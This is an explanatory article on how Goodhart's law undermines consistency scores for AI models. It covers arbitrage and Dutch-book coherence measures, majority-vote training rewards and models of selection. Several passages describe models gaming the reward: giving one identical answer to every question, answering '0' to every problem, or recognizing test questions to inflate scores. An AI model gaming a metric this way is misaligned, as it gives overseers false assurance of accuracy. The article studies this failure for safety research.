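# How Goodhart's Law Acts on Consistency Scores: Regressional, Extremal, Causal and Adversarial Failure

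## What consistency scores measure and the four ways an optimized measure fails

A consistency score measures how well an AI system's answers fit together, and researchers can compute it without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance of no rain. These add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong, and a reader can tell without waiting for tomorrow's weather. Researchers use such scores to compare models, and some now train models to score higher.

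Goodhart's law is a reason to worry about such training. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original statement, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now use the name for a broader pattern, in which optimizing a measurable proxy for a goal makes the proxy track the goal less well. Here the proxy is consistency and the goal is accuracy. A set of fully correct answers is always consistent, but a set can also be consistent when every answer in it is wrong. The open questions are when and how optimizing consistency makes it a worse guide to accuracy.

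### Why score answers without an answer key

Sometimes there is no answer key to grade a model against. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human strength. No human can grade its evaluation of a position, but a beginner can see that rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions, applied seven random rotations and reflections to each, and compared the engine's evaluations, which run from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The largest difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and 0.5 in 0.09% of them. In each of those cases, the engine misjudged at least one version of the board.

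Forecasts can eventually be graded, but only after their questions resolve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built 3,000 checks on questions that resolve only in 2028, so that others can compare forecasters years before anyone can grade them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, requested forecasts of a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years away, and could measure the incoherence of the replies immediately.

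In law, people disagree about the correct decisions, and no one can observe whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended if released. Fluri and colleagues edited suspects' criminal records to make them worse and found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, no longer refused bail in 78 of 1,560 cases. These switches reveal errors even when the right bail policy is unknown, because an extra felony should not help a suspect get bail.

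Training is another reason to measure consistency. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that for a model to surpass humans, it must at some point train on problems that humans cannot solve and so cannot mark. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that some faults are invisible in any single answer. Its main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward the user's opinions. Each answer may read well on its own, and the fault appears only when someone asks the same question twice, with different opinions attached, and compares the answers.

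### What a check is, and what a violation proves

Fluri and colleagues define a check as a pair of relations. Write x₁, …, xₙ for some questions and y₁, …, yₙ for their correct answers, which exist but which nobody may know. P is a relation on the questions and Q a relation on the answers, and the check is valid if

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

A model f passes if its own answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) satisfy Q whenever the questions satisfy P. In one example, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. A team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the forecaster must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it.

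If every answer were correct, the model's answers would be the y's, which satisfy Q. A violation of Q therefore proves that at least one answer is wrong, though the check does not show which one. Passing the check does not prove that the answers are correct, because Q usually holds for many combinations of answers. In the Argentina case, half of all possible pairs of probabilities pass. Fluri and colleagues make the same point with a maxim from software testing, that finding no bugs does not mean there are none.

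A violation shows an error only if the check itself is valid. When a check is invalid, the cause is usually a bad paraphrase. If a reworded question could plausibly refer to a different event, P does not hold, and the "violation" may be two good answers to two different questions. Fluri and colleagues reviewed their paraphrases by hand and concede that some bad ones may remain.

An event either happens or does not, but a good forecaster may rightly give it a probability of 0.3. Paleka and colleagues therefore require Q to hold both for every possible set of outcomes and for the forecasts of any world model that handles uncertainty correctly. If a forecaster's probabilities violate Q, at least one of them differs from what such a model would have given.

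### Logical checks on related questions

The most direct way to turn consistency checks into a score is to ask a model logically related questions and measure how badly its answers violate the relation. Paleka and colleagues use ten relations. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1. If one event implies another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. The probability of P times the probability of Q given P must equal the probability of both P and Q.

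To put the size of a violation in one unit across all such relations, economists and computer scientists have borrowed the idea of arbitrage. Imagine a bettor who may buy or sell bets at the model's stated probabilities. A stake of b on an event with stated probability p costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The arbitrage score is the largest profit per unit of total stake that the bettor can guarantee whatever happens. In symbols, with Mᵢⱼ equal to 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, it is

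max over stakes b, with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1, of the min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

A set of bets that wins in every outcome is called a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that no Dutch book exists if and only if a single probability distribution agrees with all the stated probabilities. Probabilities are called coherent when such a distribution exists. So if a model's answers to a set of questions have an arbitrage score of zero, those same answers will pass every other test of probabilistic coherence.

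In an example from their own data, Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's possible next-day returns into ranges, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges do not overlap and together make up the wide one, so the first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833.

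The bettor buys a third of a unit on each narrow range, which costs (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611, and sells a third of a unit on the wide range, which brings in 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If the return lands in either narrow range, the winning bet pays a third and the bettor owes a third on the wide range. If it lands outside, nobody owes anything. Either way the bettor keeps the difference, 0.01113 per unit staked. This is also the smallest distance the model's answers would have to move to become coherent. If each narrow probability rises by 0.01113 and the wide one falls by the same amount, the narrow two add up to the wide one.

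Arbitrage scores can weight the same error differently. Paleka and colleagues use a different betting scheme, a logarithmic market maker, which penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Take the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) for an event and its negation. Each pair's sum is off from 1 by 0.1, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both. The logarithmic formula gives about 0.010 for the first pair and about 0.057 for the second. Optimizing one score would therefore favor different corrections than optimizing the other.

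### Agreement among repeated samples

A score can also come from a single question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce several different answers, and the share of samples that agree is a measure of consistency. Shafayat and colleagues make this into a training signal for mathematics. At each step their procedure draws 32 solutions to a problem, extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as a stand-in for the truth. The majority-vote reward is then

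r(y) = 1 if the final answer of y matches the majority answer, and 0 otherwise.

*TTVS* (2026), a method for training a model on unlabelled test questions, uses the same rule. A gold reward has the same form but uses the known correct answer instead of the majority answer.

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions end in 12, eight end in 15, and the remaining four are scattered. The majority-vote reward credits the 20, so it averages 0.625. If the right answer is 15, the gold reward averages 0.25, and the majority-vote reward credits 20 wrong solutions and none of the eight right ones. The method is appealing because a majority answer is right more often than a single sample, at least on the mathematics problems where researchers have mostly tried it.

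*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority vote can be wrong. The batch of samples may happen to favor an answer other than the model's most probable one, or the most probable answer may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples helps only in the first case. In the second, it makes the vote more likely to be wrong. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a single sample is right with probability 0.40, a majority of three with probability 0.35, and a majority of fifteen with probability 0.21.

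### The fit of a whole set of labels

The broadest kind of score applies to a whole set of answers. Pres and colleagues write it as a function φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ), where the y's here are the model's outputs. In their simplest version, φ is 0 if the outputs satisfy the required relation and −1 if they do not. Logical checks are special cases with small n. With larger sets, a researcher can use the score to find labels as well as check them, by trying different assignments of "true" and "false" to many claims and keeping the most consistent one.

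Suppose five runners finish a race without ties, and there are ten claims of the form "this runner beat that one", one for each pair. Of the 1,024 ways to label the claims true or false, 120 describe a possible finishing order. Coherence alone therefore eliminates almost nine tenths of the labelings, but it doesn't show which of the remaining 120 is correct. One of them is the exact reverse of the true finishing order and has every label wrong.

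### Coherent and wrong

The Brier score is the common measure of accuracy for probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. To compare coherence with accuracy, the table gives the Brier score and Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage score for four forecasters, who each state a probability for an event and for its negation.

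| Event, negation | Arbitrage score | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.725 |

The forecasters in the top two rows disagree on everything but are equally coherent. If the event happens, the incoherent forecaster in the bottom row beats two of the three coherent ones by a wide margin.

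Using more checks than negation alone may help separate good forecasters from bad ones. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 but the forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that both events happen. They expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent model of the world.

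But a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about the world. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster is coherent on any set of events, because certainty about one outcome is itself a probability distribution. Andrews makes the same point about rationality in general, arguing that a model could satisfy every axiom of rational choice with arbitrary beliefs and aims. Adding more consistency checks therefore rules out careless errors but not dogmatic ones.

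Shafayat and colleagues observe that, at the extreme, a model can collect the maximum majority-vote reward by giving an identical response to every question. Pres and colleagues recommend against training on consistency alone because models can be so cautious that they never contradict themselves. These examples don't show that optimization will actually produce such models. Among existing models, coherence and accuracy tend to go together, and the four mechanisms are ways that optimization might break that relationship.

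### Four mechanisms, and what would reveal each

Manheim and Garrabrant develop a list that Garrabrant published in 2017. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M. G and M each assign a number to every possible state of some system, and the regulator permits only the states in which M is at least some threshold c. Raising c means optimizing harder. For a consistency score, the states might be candidate models, where M would be their consistency and G their accuracy.

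Noise alone is enough to cause *regressional Goodhart*. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, so a state with a very high M probably has both a high G and noise that happened to raise M. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, on average half of any lead in M comes from noise. Selecting for high M still works, since expected G keeps rising with c, but it works less well than M suggests, as with any inexact metric. Likewise, someone who picks the most consistent of many models is also selecting for consistency unrelated to knowledge, and so gets less accuracy than the score suggested.

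To identify regressional failure, one needs a group of models that nobody has altered to raise their consistency scores, and correct answers to at least some of the questions. The sign of it is that the most consistent models are more accurate than average, but their accuracy stands out less than their consistency, and the same rough relation between the two holds up to the highest scores. A comparison across existing models can show this pattern if there are enough of them. With only a handful, a noisy relation looks much like no relation. One can use a mathematical model to calculate how large the shortfall in accuracy should be for a given amount of noise.

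*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when strong selection reaches a range where M and G are no longer related as they are in ordinary cases. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the regulator relied on a simplified model of the relation that was accurate enough over the usual range, like a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. In the other, the relation itself changes at some point, so that G = M + x up to a value a and G = M + y beyond it. They mention wind gauges, which can read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. Among ordinary models, higher consistency scores may mostly reflect greater knowledge, while nearly perfect scores may belong to the dogmatists and to the models that always say the same thing.

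The sign of extremal failure is that accuracy rises with consistency for a while, then flattens or falls, even when someone only selects among candidates without altering them. Comparing ordinary models is unlikely to reveal this pattern, because ordinary models by definition don't have extreme consistency scores. Better evidence comes from choosing the most consistent of ten candidates, then of a thousand, then of a million, and measuring accuracy each time. A search over sets of labels makes this practical, since a computer can try many assignments and a researcher who holds back the correct labels can grade the selected set afterwards.

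*Causal Goodhart* arises when the regulator intervenes rather than selects. Suppose that careful reasoning makes a model both consistent and accurate. Consistency and accuracy will then be correlated across models, but raising consistency another way leaves the reasoning unchanged and need not make the answers more correct. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who changes pupils' test scores, which doesn't teach them anything. They also describe interventions on a common cause of the metric and the goal, and on a link in the causal chain between them. Unlike regressional and extremal failures, causal failure can occur even when the regulator understands the original relation perfectly, because the intervention alters that relation.

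Moving each of the three probabilities in the stock example by 0.01113, as described above, removes the arbitrage on them. It also improves the mean Brier score over the three events by about 0.0001, whatever the outcome. Repairing coherence can therefore improve accuracy, but the gain here is negligible next to the difference of 0.80 between the two coherent forecasters at the top of the table.

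Identifying causal Goodhart requires an experiment in which someone deliberately changes consistency, leaves as much else alone as possible, and measures whether accuracy changes with it. Even a strong correlation across models is not enough, because nobody has intervened on anything. Training on a consistency reward does intervene on the model, but it also pushes the score to extremes, so a run in which accuracy first rises and then collapses fits both an extremal and a causal account. One way to separate them would be to find candidates with equally high scores that were not trained on this reward, and grade their accuracy. If they are accurate and the trained model is not, the intervention caused the failure.

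*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent who learns which metric the regulator will use. The metric is G + X, where X is the error, and the agent favours states in which a large X coincides with the agent's own goal. When the regulator later selects for high values of the metric, it also selects for large values of X, which serves the agent's goal. They also cover cases in which the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward, as in the possibly apocryphal story of a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A developer or model that gains from a high consistency score may produce agreement in ways that don't improve accuracy, such as recognizing the test questions and answering them as a set.

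A high score with low accuracy does not show that a failure is adversarial, because the other three mechanisms can also produce one. A model that passes familiar checks and fails new ones is not proof either, since it may only have overfitted. Paleka and colleagues warn that a learning model could "Goodhart" a consistency metric and suggest having an adversary invent new checks during training, which would be a sensible defence against both overfitting and adversarial failure. To show that a failure is adversarial, a study has to establish the adversary's separate goal. It might give a model a known objective beforehand, vary what the model stands to gain from a high score while keeping the questions fixed, or document a case in which somebody's motive is on record. Motive also decides how to classify some cases. A teacher who changes test scores is an example of causal Goodhart if the teacher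 is the one who wants the pupils to learn. If the teacher is an employee whose pay depends on the scores, Manheim and Garrabrant count the same act as adversarial. With a model in training, it is much less clear whose goal the act serves, and researchers draw the line between causal and adversarial failure in different places.

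## Mathematical models of selection on a coherence score

Suppose a developer has many candidate models and no answer key, and picks the most consistent one. Its accuracy depends on how consistency and accuracy vary together across the candidates, especially among the most consistent few. With simple assumptions about this relationship, one can calculate the expected gain in accuracy and the point at which further selection starts to reduce it. These calculations apply to regressional, extremal and causal failure, but not to adversarial failure, because none of them includes an agent with its own goal.

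### Noise alone

In the simplest model, consistency and accuracy are jointly normal with correlation r. A candidate that is z standard deviations above average in consistency is then, on average, rz standard deviations above average in accuracy.

When r = 0.6, the most consistent of 10 candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in consistency, so its expected lead in accuracy is 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92 standard deviations. With 100 candidates, the leads in consistency and accuracy are 2.51 and 1.50, and with 1,000 they are 3.24 and 1.94. Each tenfold increase in the pool adds less than the one before, but the expected gain never becomes a loss, however large the pool. This is purely regressional Goodhart. Even so, the most consistent of 10 candidates will be less accurate than the average candidate about one time in seven.

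Selection also weakens the correlation between consistency and accuracy among the selected candidates. In this example, the correlation drops from 0.6 in the whole pool to 0.29 within the most consistent tenth and 0.23 within the most consistent hundredth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal distributions it keeps falling toward zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this "benign" because the goal keeps rising while the correlation fades. A researcher who compares only the leading models may therefore find hardly any relation between consistency and accuracy, even though selecting for consistency still yields more accurate models.

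One might object that the error in a consistency score is unlikely to be independent of accuracy. Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for this. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c the covariance between them. Among candidates whose score exceeds a high threshold m, the expected goal is then approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

This is the rz rule in raw units instead of standard deviations. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive, so selection helps. If the error varies more than the goal and has a strong negative correlation with it, a + c can be negative, and selecting for consistency then favors inaccurate models. But r would also be negative, and grading a reasonable number of ordinary models would reveal this. As long as everything is normally distributed, the relation between consistency and accuracy among ordinary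 candidates predicts the relation among extreme ones.

### A rare type with perfect agreement

Nobody can check that the bell curve holds for candidates more extreme than any they have seen. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is perfectly consistent but has almost no accuracy, perhaps because it gives the same reply to every question. If no ordinary candidate scores perfectly, the developer will pick a candidate of this type whenever the pool contains one. A pool of n candidates contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% at n = 10, 63% at n = 1,000 and 99% at n = 5,000.

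To see the effect on accuracy, suppose the ordinary candidates follow the model above with r = 0.6, and the rare type's accuracy is five standard deviations below their average. If ordinary candidates average 60% correct with a standard deviation of 12 points, the rare type gets 0% correct. Leads in accuracy are in standard deviations.

| Candidates | Expected lead without the rare type | Chance of picking the rare type | Expected lead with it |
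|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.92 | 1% | +0.86 |
| 40 | +1.30 | 4% | +1.05 |
| 100 | +1.50 | 10% | +0.89 |
| 1,000 | +1.94 | 63% | −2.45 |
| 5,000 | +2.21 | 99% | −4.95 |

The expected lead peaks at around 40 candidates. By about 300 it is gone, and beyond that the developer would do better to pick a model at random. This is extremal Goodhart, and a small pilot study would probably miss it. Someone who grades 100 candidates has a 90% chance of seeing none of the rare type, and would then report a reassuring correlation of 0.6.

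The turning point depends almost entirely on how rare the bad type is. If one candidate in a million is bad, a developer choosing among 1,000 candidates would pick a bad one only 0.1% of the time, while a computer search through several million would almost certainly find one. That frequency can't be derived from the mathematics, but the mathematics does suggest the precaution of picking at random from the most consistent tenth instead of taking the single most consistent candidate. The rare type makes up only 1% of that tenth, so the expected lead is about 1.0 however large the pool. That is nearly as good as the peak in the table, and the developer doesn't need to know where the peak is.

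### Heavy-tailed error

The rare type was invented to make selection fail, but in several theorems related results follow from the distribution of the error alone. These results depend on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Incomes, unlike human heights, are heavy-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang add an independent error ξ to the goal, so that M = G + ξ, and keep only the candidates in the top fraction α by M. Suppose G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its average without selection is 0.5. If ξ is exponentially distributed, the expected goal of the selected candidates rises as α shrinks and then levels off, at about 0.9 when the average error is 0.1. It levels off because the amount by which an exponential variable exceeds a threshold has the same distribution for every threshold.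 Once the threshold for M is above 1, the highest possible value of G, raising it further only selects for larger errors. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which stricter selection stops helping but does no harm.

If ξ follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the expected goal climbs, then drops sharply, and ends up back at 0.5. An enormous M is by then almost always due to an enormous error, and an enormous error is as likely to occur with a bad candidate as with a good one. Along the way the correlation between M and G among the top candidates turns negative. To see why, let β be the exponent of the power law. The expected measure for a candidate with goal g that clears a high threshold m is

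m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

With β = 4 and m = 10, this is 15 for the worst candidates (g = 0) and 14.5 for the best (g = 1). A bad candidate needs a larger error to clear the threshold, and with power-law errors the average overshoot is proportional to the error needed. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the result reverses, and the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find a similar division between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, selecting for ever higher scores returns the expected goal value to its average without selection. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal is unbounded above, the expected goal value grows without limit. Both results again require the error to be independent of the goal.

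The correlation among ordinary candidates isn't enough to determine which case applies. As a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting a fraction no smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. At ρ = 0.9 this permits picking from roughly the top half, and picking from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.6 the formula gives a fraction above 1, so no selection would be safe, whereas the normal model permits any amount of selection at the same correlation. They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measure and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among the settings was 56,539.

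In these theorems, extreme selection at worst brings no improvement when the error is independent of the goal, but dependent error can make the outcome worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse, and the expected goal of the selected candidates falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out a case in which the goal is never negative and large errors tend to occur where it is close to zero, so selection drives the expected goal to zero. With a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the expected goal is about 1/100 if the error's tail has shape 3 and 1/1,000 if it has shape 4, even though the second tail is lighter. They reserve the term "strong" for cases like this, in which the goal goes to its minimum. Under their definitions, the uniform goal with power-law error is a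 weak case, although the earlier paper called it strong.

Even thin-tailed error can cap the gain if it depends on the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normal with standard deviation 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of average have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. A very high score then nearly always comes from a mediocre candidate with a large positive error, not from an exceptional candidate, whose score is exact. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected goal as 0. It is actually 1, because the selected candidates concentrate at the top of the noisy range, but the gain is still capped.

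For consistency scores, dependent error is the realistic assumption. The error here is the consistency that a model's knowledge doesn't account for, and a model that repeats one reply has a lot of it because it knows so little. The rare type is an extreme example of this dependence. Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that dependence matters more than how heavy the tails are. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two reward models, trained to imitate human ratings of text, and found that the scores mostly fit a light-tailed distribution. Yet in earlier experiments by other researchers, training against small reward models eventually made the text worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the error depends on quality.

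### The floor at zero incoherence

All these theorems let the threshold rise without limit, but consistency scores are bounded. An arbitrage score can't fall below zero, and no more than 100% of a model's samples can agree. Strictly speaking, the error therefore has no heavy tail in the direction of selection.

This rules out one kind of failure. Developers often limit training by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far a trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the model it started as. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. If some responses have rewards above a million, the model can add 1 to its average reward by producing them once in a million times, and a change that small adds almost no KL divergence. They point out that a bounded reward prevents this.

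The rare type can still become common when the reward is bounded. Suppose that a consistency reward runs from 0 to 1, that ordinary responses earn 0.6, and that one response in 1,000 is wrong but earns 1. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β (no relation to the exponent above) sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The wrong response makes up 5% of the output at β = 0.1 and 75% at β = 0.05. A strong enough penalty can therefore hold back the rare type, but a developer without an answer key has no obvious way to find out how strong it must be.

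The floor has another consequence. Once every remaining candidate is fully coherent, the score is the same for all of them and further selection on it is impossible. The accuracy of the winner is then simply the average accuracy of the coherent candidates, or of whichever ones a tie-breaking rule favours. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions this is at least a weak Goodhart's law unless every coherent candidate is as accurate as possible. (Repairing one forecast by moving it to the nearest coherent one is a different operation, and comes with a guarantee that selection lacks.)

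The process that produced the candidates often determines which coherent answer is selected. In the race with five runners described earlier, 120 of the 1,024 ways to label the ten claims are coherent. If someone picks one of the 120 at random, half of its labels are correct on average, the same as for a labeling picked at random from all 1,024. Coherence raises the chance that all ten labels are right from one in 1,024 to one in 120, and it raises the chance that all ten are wrong by the same amount.

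Now suppose a model labels each of ten claims independently and is right 70% of the time, and someone draws labelings from it until one is coherent. About 19% of the labelings are coherent, and on average 79% of the labels in those are correct. The chance that all ten labels are right rises from 3% to 15%. For a model that is right only 30% of the time, the same procedure lowers the average to 21%. Requiring coherence exaggerates the model's existing tendency, because labels that must fit together usually end up in the pattern that most of them already match.

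### Majority vote, question by question

Training on a majority-vote reward has much the same effect on repeated answers to a single question, because it makes the most common answer even more common. If the questions don't affect one another, the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with two possible answers each, and before training it is right 70% of the time on seven of them and 30% of the time on the other three. Its accuracy is 58%. After training, it is always right on the seven and always wrong on the three, so its accuracy rises to 70%. If it instead starts at 70% on four questions and 40% on six, its accuracy falls from 52% to 40%. Agreement rises to 100% in both cases, and the reward does not distinguish between them.

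If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, training raises its accuracy on that question by 1 − p when the right answer is the most common one, and lowers it by p otherwise. The second set of questions gains 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 correct answers and loses 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. With more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common with less than half of the samples. If it has 30% and no wrong answer has more than 20%, training raises it to 100%. This may be part of why the method does well on open-ended mathematics problems, where a model's mistakes can be spread over many different numbers.

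Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state this as a proposition about "model collapse" in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Let y* be the model's most probable answer. If training maximizes the majority-vote reward by gradient ascent, the probability of y* converges to 1, and if y* is wrong, the model learns to earn the reward without solving the problem. They assume that any KL penalty is negligible and that the policy is "tabular", meaning that every possible response has its own adjustable parameter, so changing one response's parameter affects other responses only because the probabilities must add up to 1. Their proof also treats y* as the winner of every vote, although a finite sample will sometimes favour another answer.

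The proof has a gap. Zhang and colleagues show that the probability of y* keeps increasing and can't exceed 1, and conclude that it converges to 1, but an increasing quantity with an upper limit may level off below that limit. Their own equations for the training dynamics close the gap. When y* alone earns the reward, its probability p grows at a rate of at least p²(1 − p)², which stays positive until p reaches 1. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) contains a similar theorem that also gives the rate of convergence. If the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1 geometrically, with the remaining difference shrinking by a roughly constant factor at each step.

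"Collapse" here means a loss of variety, and accuracy may well improve. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, on a majority-vote reward. Its score on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems rose from 63.6% to 67.8%. The entropy of its mathematical reasoning, a measure of how varied its word choices are, fell from 0.150 to 0.065. With a gold reward, entropy fell further, to 0.033. Narrower output is therefore not by itself a sign that a model was rewarded for the wrong thing.

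The assumption that the likeliest answer wins every vote matters most when two answers are almost equally likely. If the model is right 55% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, the wrong answer still wins about 29% of votes among 32 samples, the number that Shafayat and colleagues draw. These upsets average out when each update is small, but a few large early updates can put the wrong answer ahead and make it more likely to win later votes. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models training as a race of this kind and counts a question as decided once an answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the sets of questions that its experiments followed for 300 training steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed its winner. The answer that is most common at the start is therefore likely but not certain to win, and a question that has settled on a wrong answer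 is unlikely to recover.

A milder reward might leave more room for recovery. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards everything about the samples except which answer was most common. In a 17-to-15 split, the 15 minority samples get no reward, just as a single stray answer would, even though the vote gives almost no reason to prefer either side.

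In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the loss on questions with a wrong majority looks causal. Agreement and accuracy may be correlated across questions before training, because a model tends to be more confident on questions it can answer correctly. Training then raises agreement directly, without changing which answer the model initially preferred. In the question-by-question model, apart from sampling error, accuracy ends at the share of questions on which the most common answer was initially right, which is 40% in the worse example above. If accuracy in a real training run drops far below that share, something the mathematical model leaves out must be responsible, such as effects that pass between questions through shared parameters. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that earns the reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. With a tabular policy and large samples,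 training could produce that model only if "0" were already the most common answer to every problem.

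## Comparisons across models: consistency as a noisy sign of accuracy

The normal model of selection takes the correlation between consistency and accuracy as an input, so it has to be measured separately. Two studies have measured it across a range of forecasters that, as far as outsiders know, nobody had trained to be consistent. In both, the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The strength of the correlation varies considerably between consistency checks, and neither study can establish whether consistency itself improves accuracy.

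### Ten checks on two sets of questions

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and asked most of them for forecasts with and without written-out reasoning. They measured accuracy on 242 questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold, and on 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. To measure consistency, they built 500 groups of related questions for each of their ten checks, 200 from the website questions and 300 from the news questions.

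The table gives the correlation across forecasters between average arbitrage score on each check and average Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column shows, by simple arithmetic, whether a forecaster could pass the check by answering 50% to everything.

| Check | What must hold | Website questions | News questions | Does 50% pass? |
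|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | yes |
| Paraphrase | rewording changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 | yes |
| Consequence | if P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | yes |
| And-or | P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | yes |
| And | (P and Q) is within the range that P and Q allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | yes |
| Or | (P or Q) is within the range that P and Q allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | yes |
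| But | (P or Q) = P + (Q but not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | no |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 | no |
| Chained conditional | the same with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 | no |
| Expected evidence | P = its average over Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 | yes |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional check correlates strongly with accuracy on both sets, while the correlation for negation changes sign. The correlations also depend on the formula used to measure violations. Paleka and colleagues also measured violations in standard deviations, relative to the sampling error expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulation. With that measure, the correlations for all ten checks together are 0.85 and 0.66 on the two sets.

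These numbers come from only 14 forecasters on the website questions and 12 on the news questions. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.62, and −0.12 to 0.83 for the 0.49. For negation on the news questions, the interval is −0.77 to 0.27, so the negative sign may be due to chance. These intervals are probably too narrow, because several of the forecasters are the same model with and without reasoning. Since 0.92 is the highest of ten noisy numbers, some drop on a second set of questions was likely.

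Consistency may track accuracy better on checks that a forecaster can't pass by always answering 50%. On the news questions, the three checks of this kind have the three highest correlations with accuracy, averaging 0.70, while the other seven average 0.03. On the website questions, the averages are 0.63 and 0.41. One explanation is that a weak forecaster can look consistent on the seven easier checks by staying close to 50%, which hides the relation between consistency and accuracy. That would be a mild case of the dependent error described earlier, where ignorance itself produces consistency. But ten checks and a dozen forecasters are too few to establish this.

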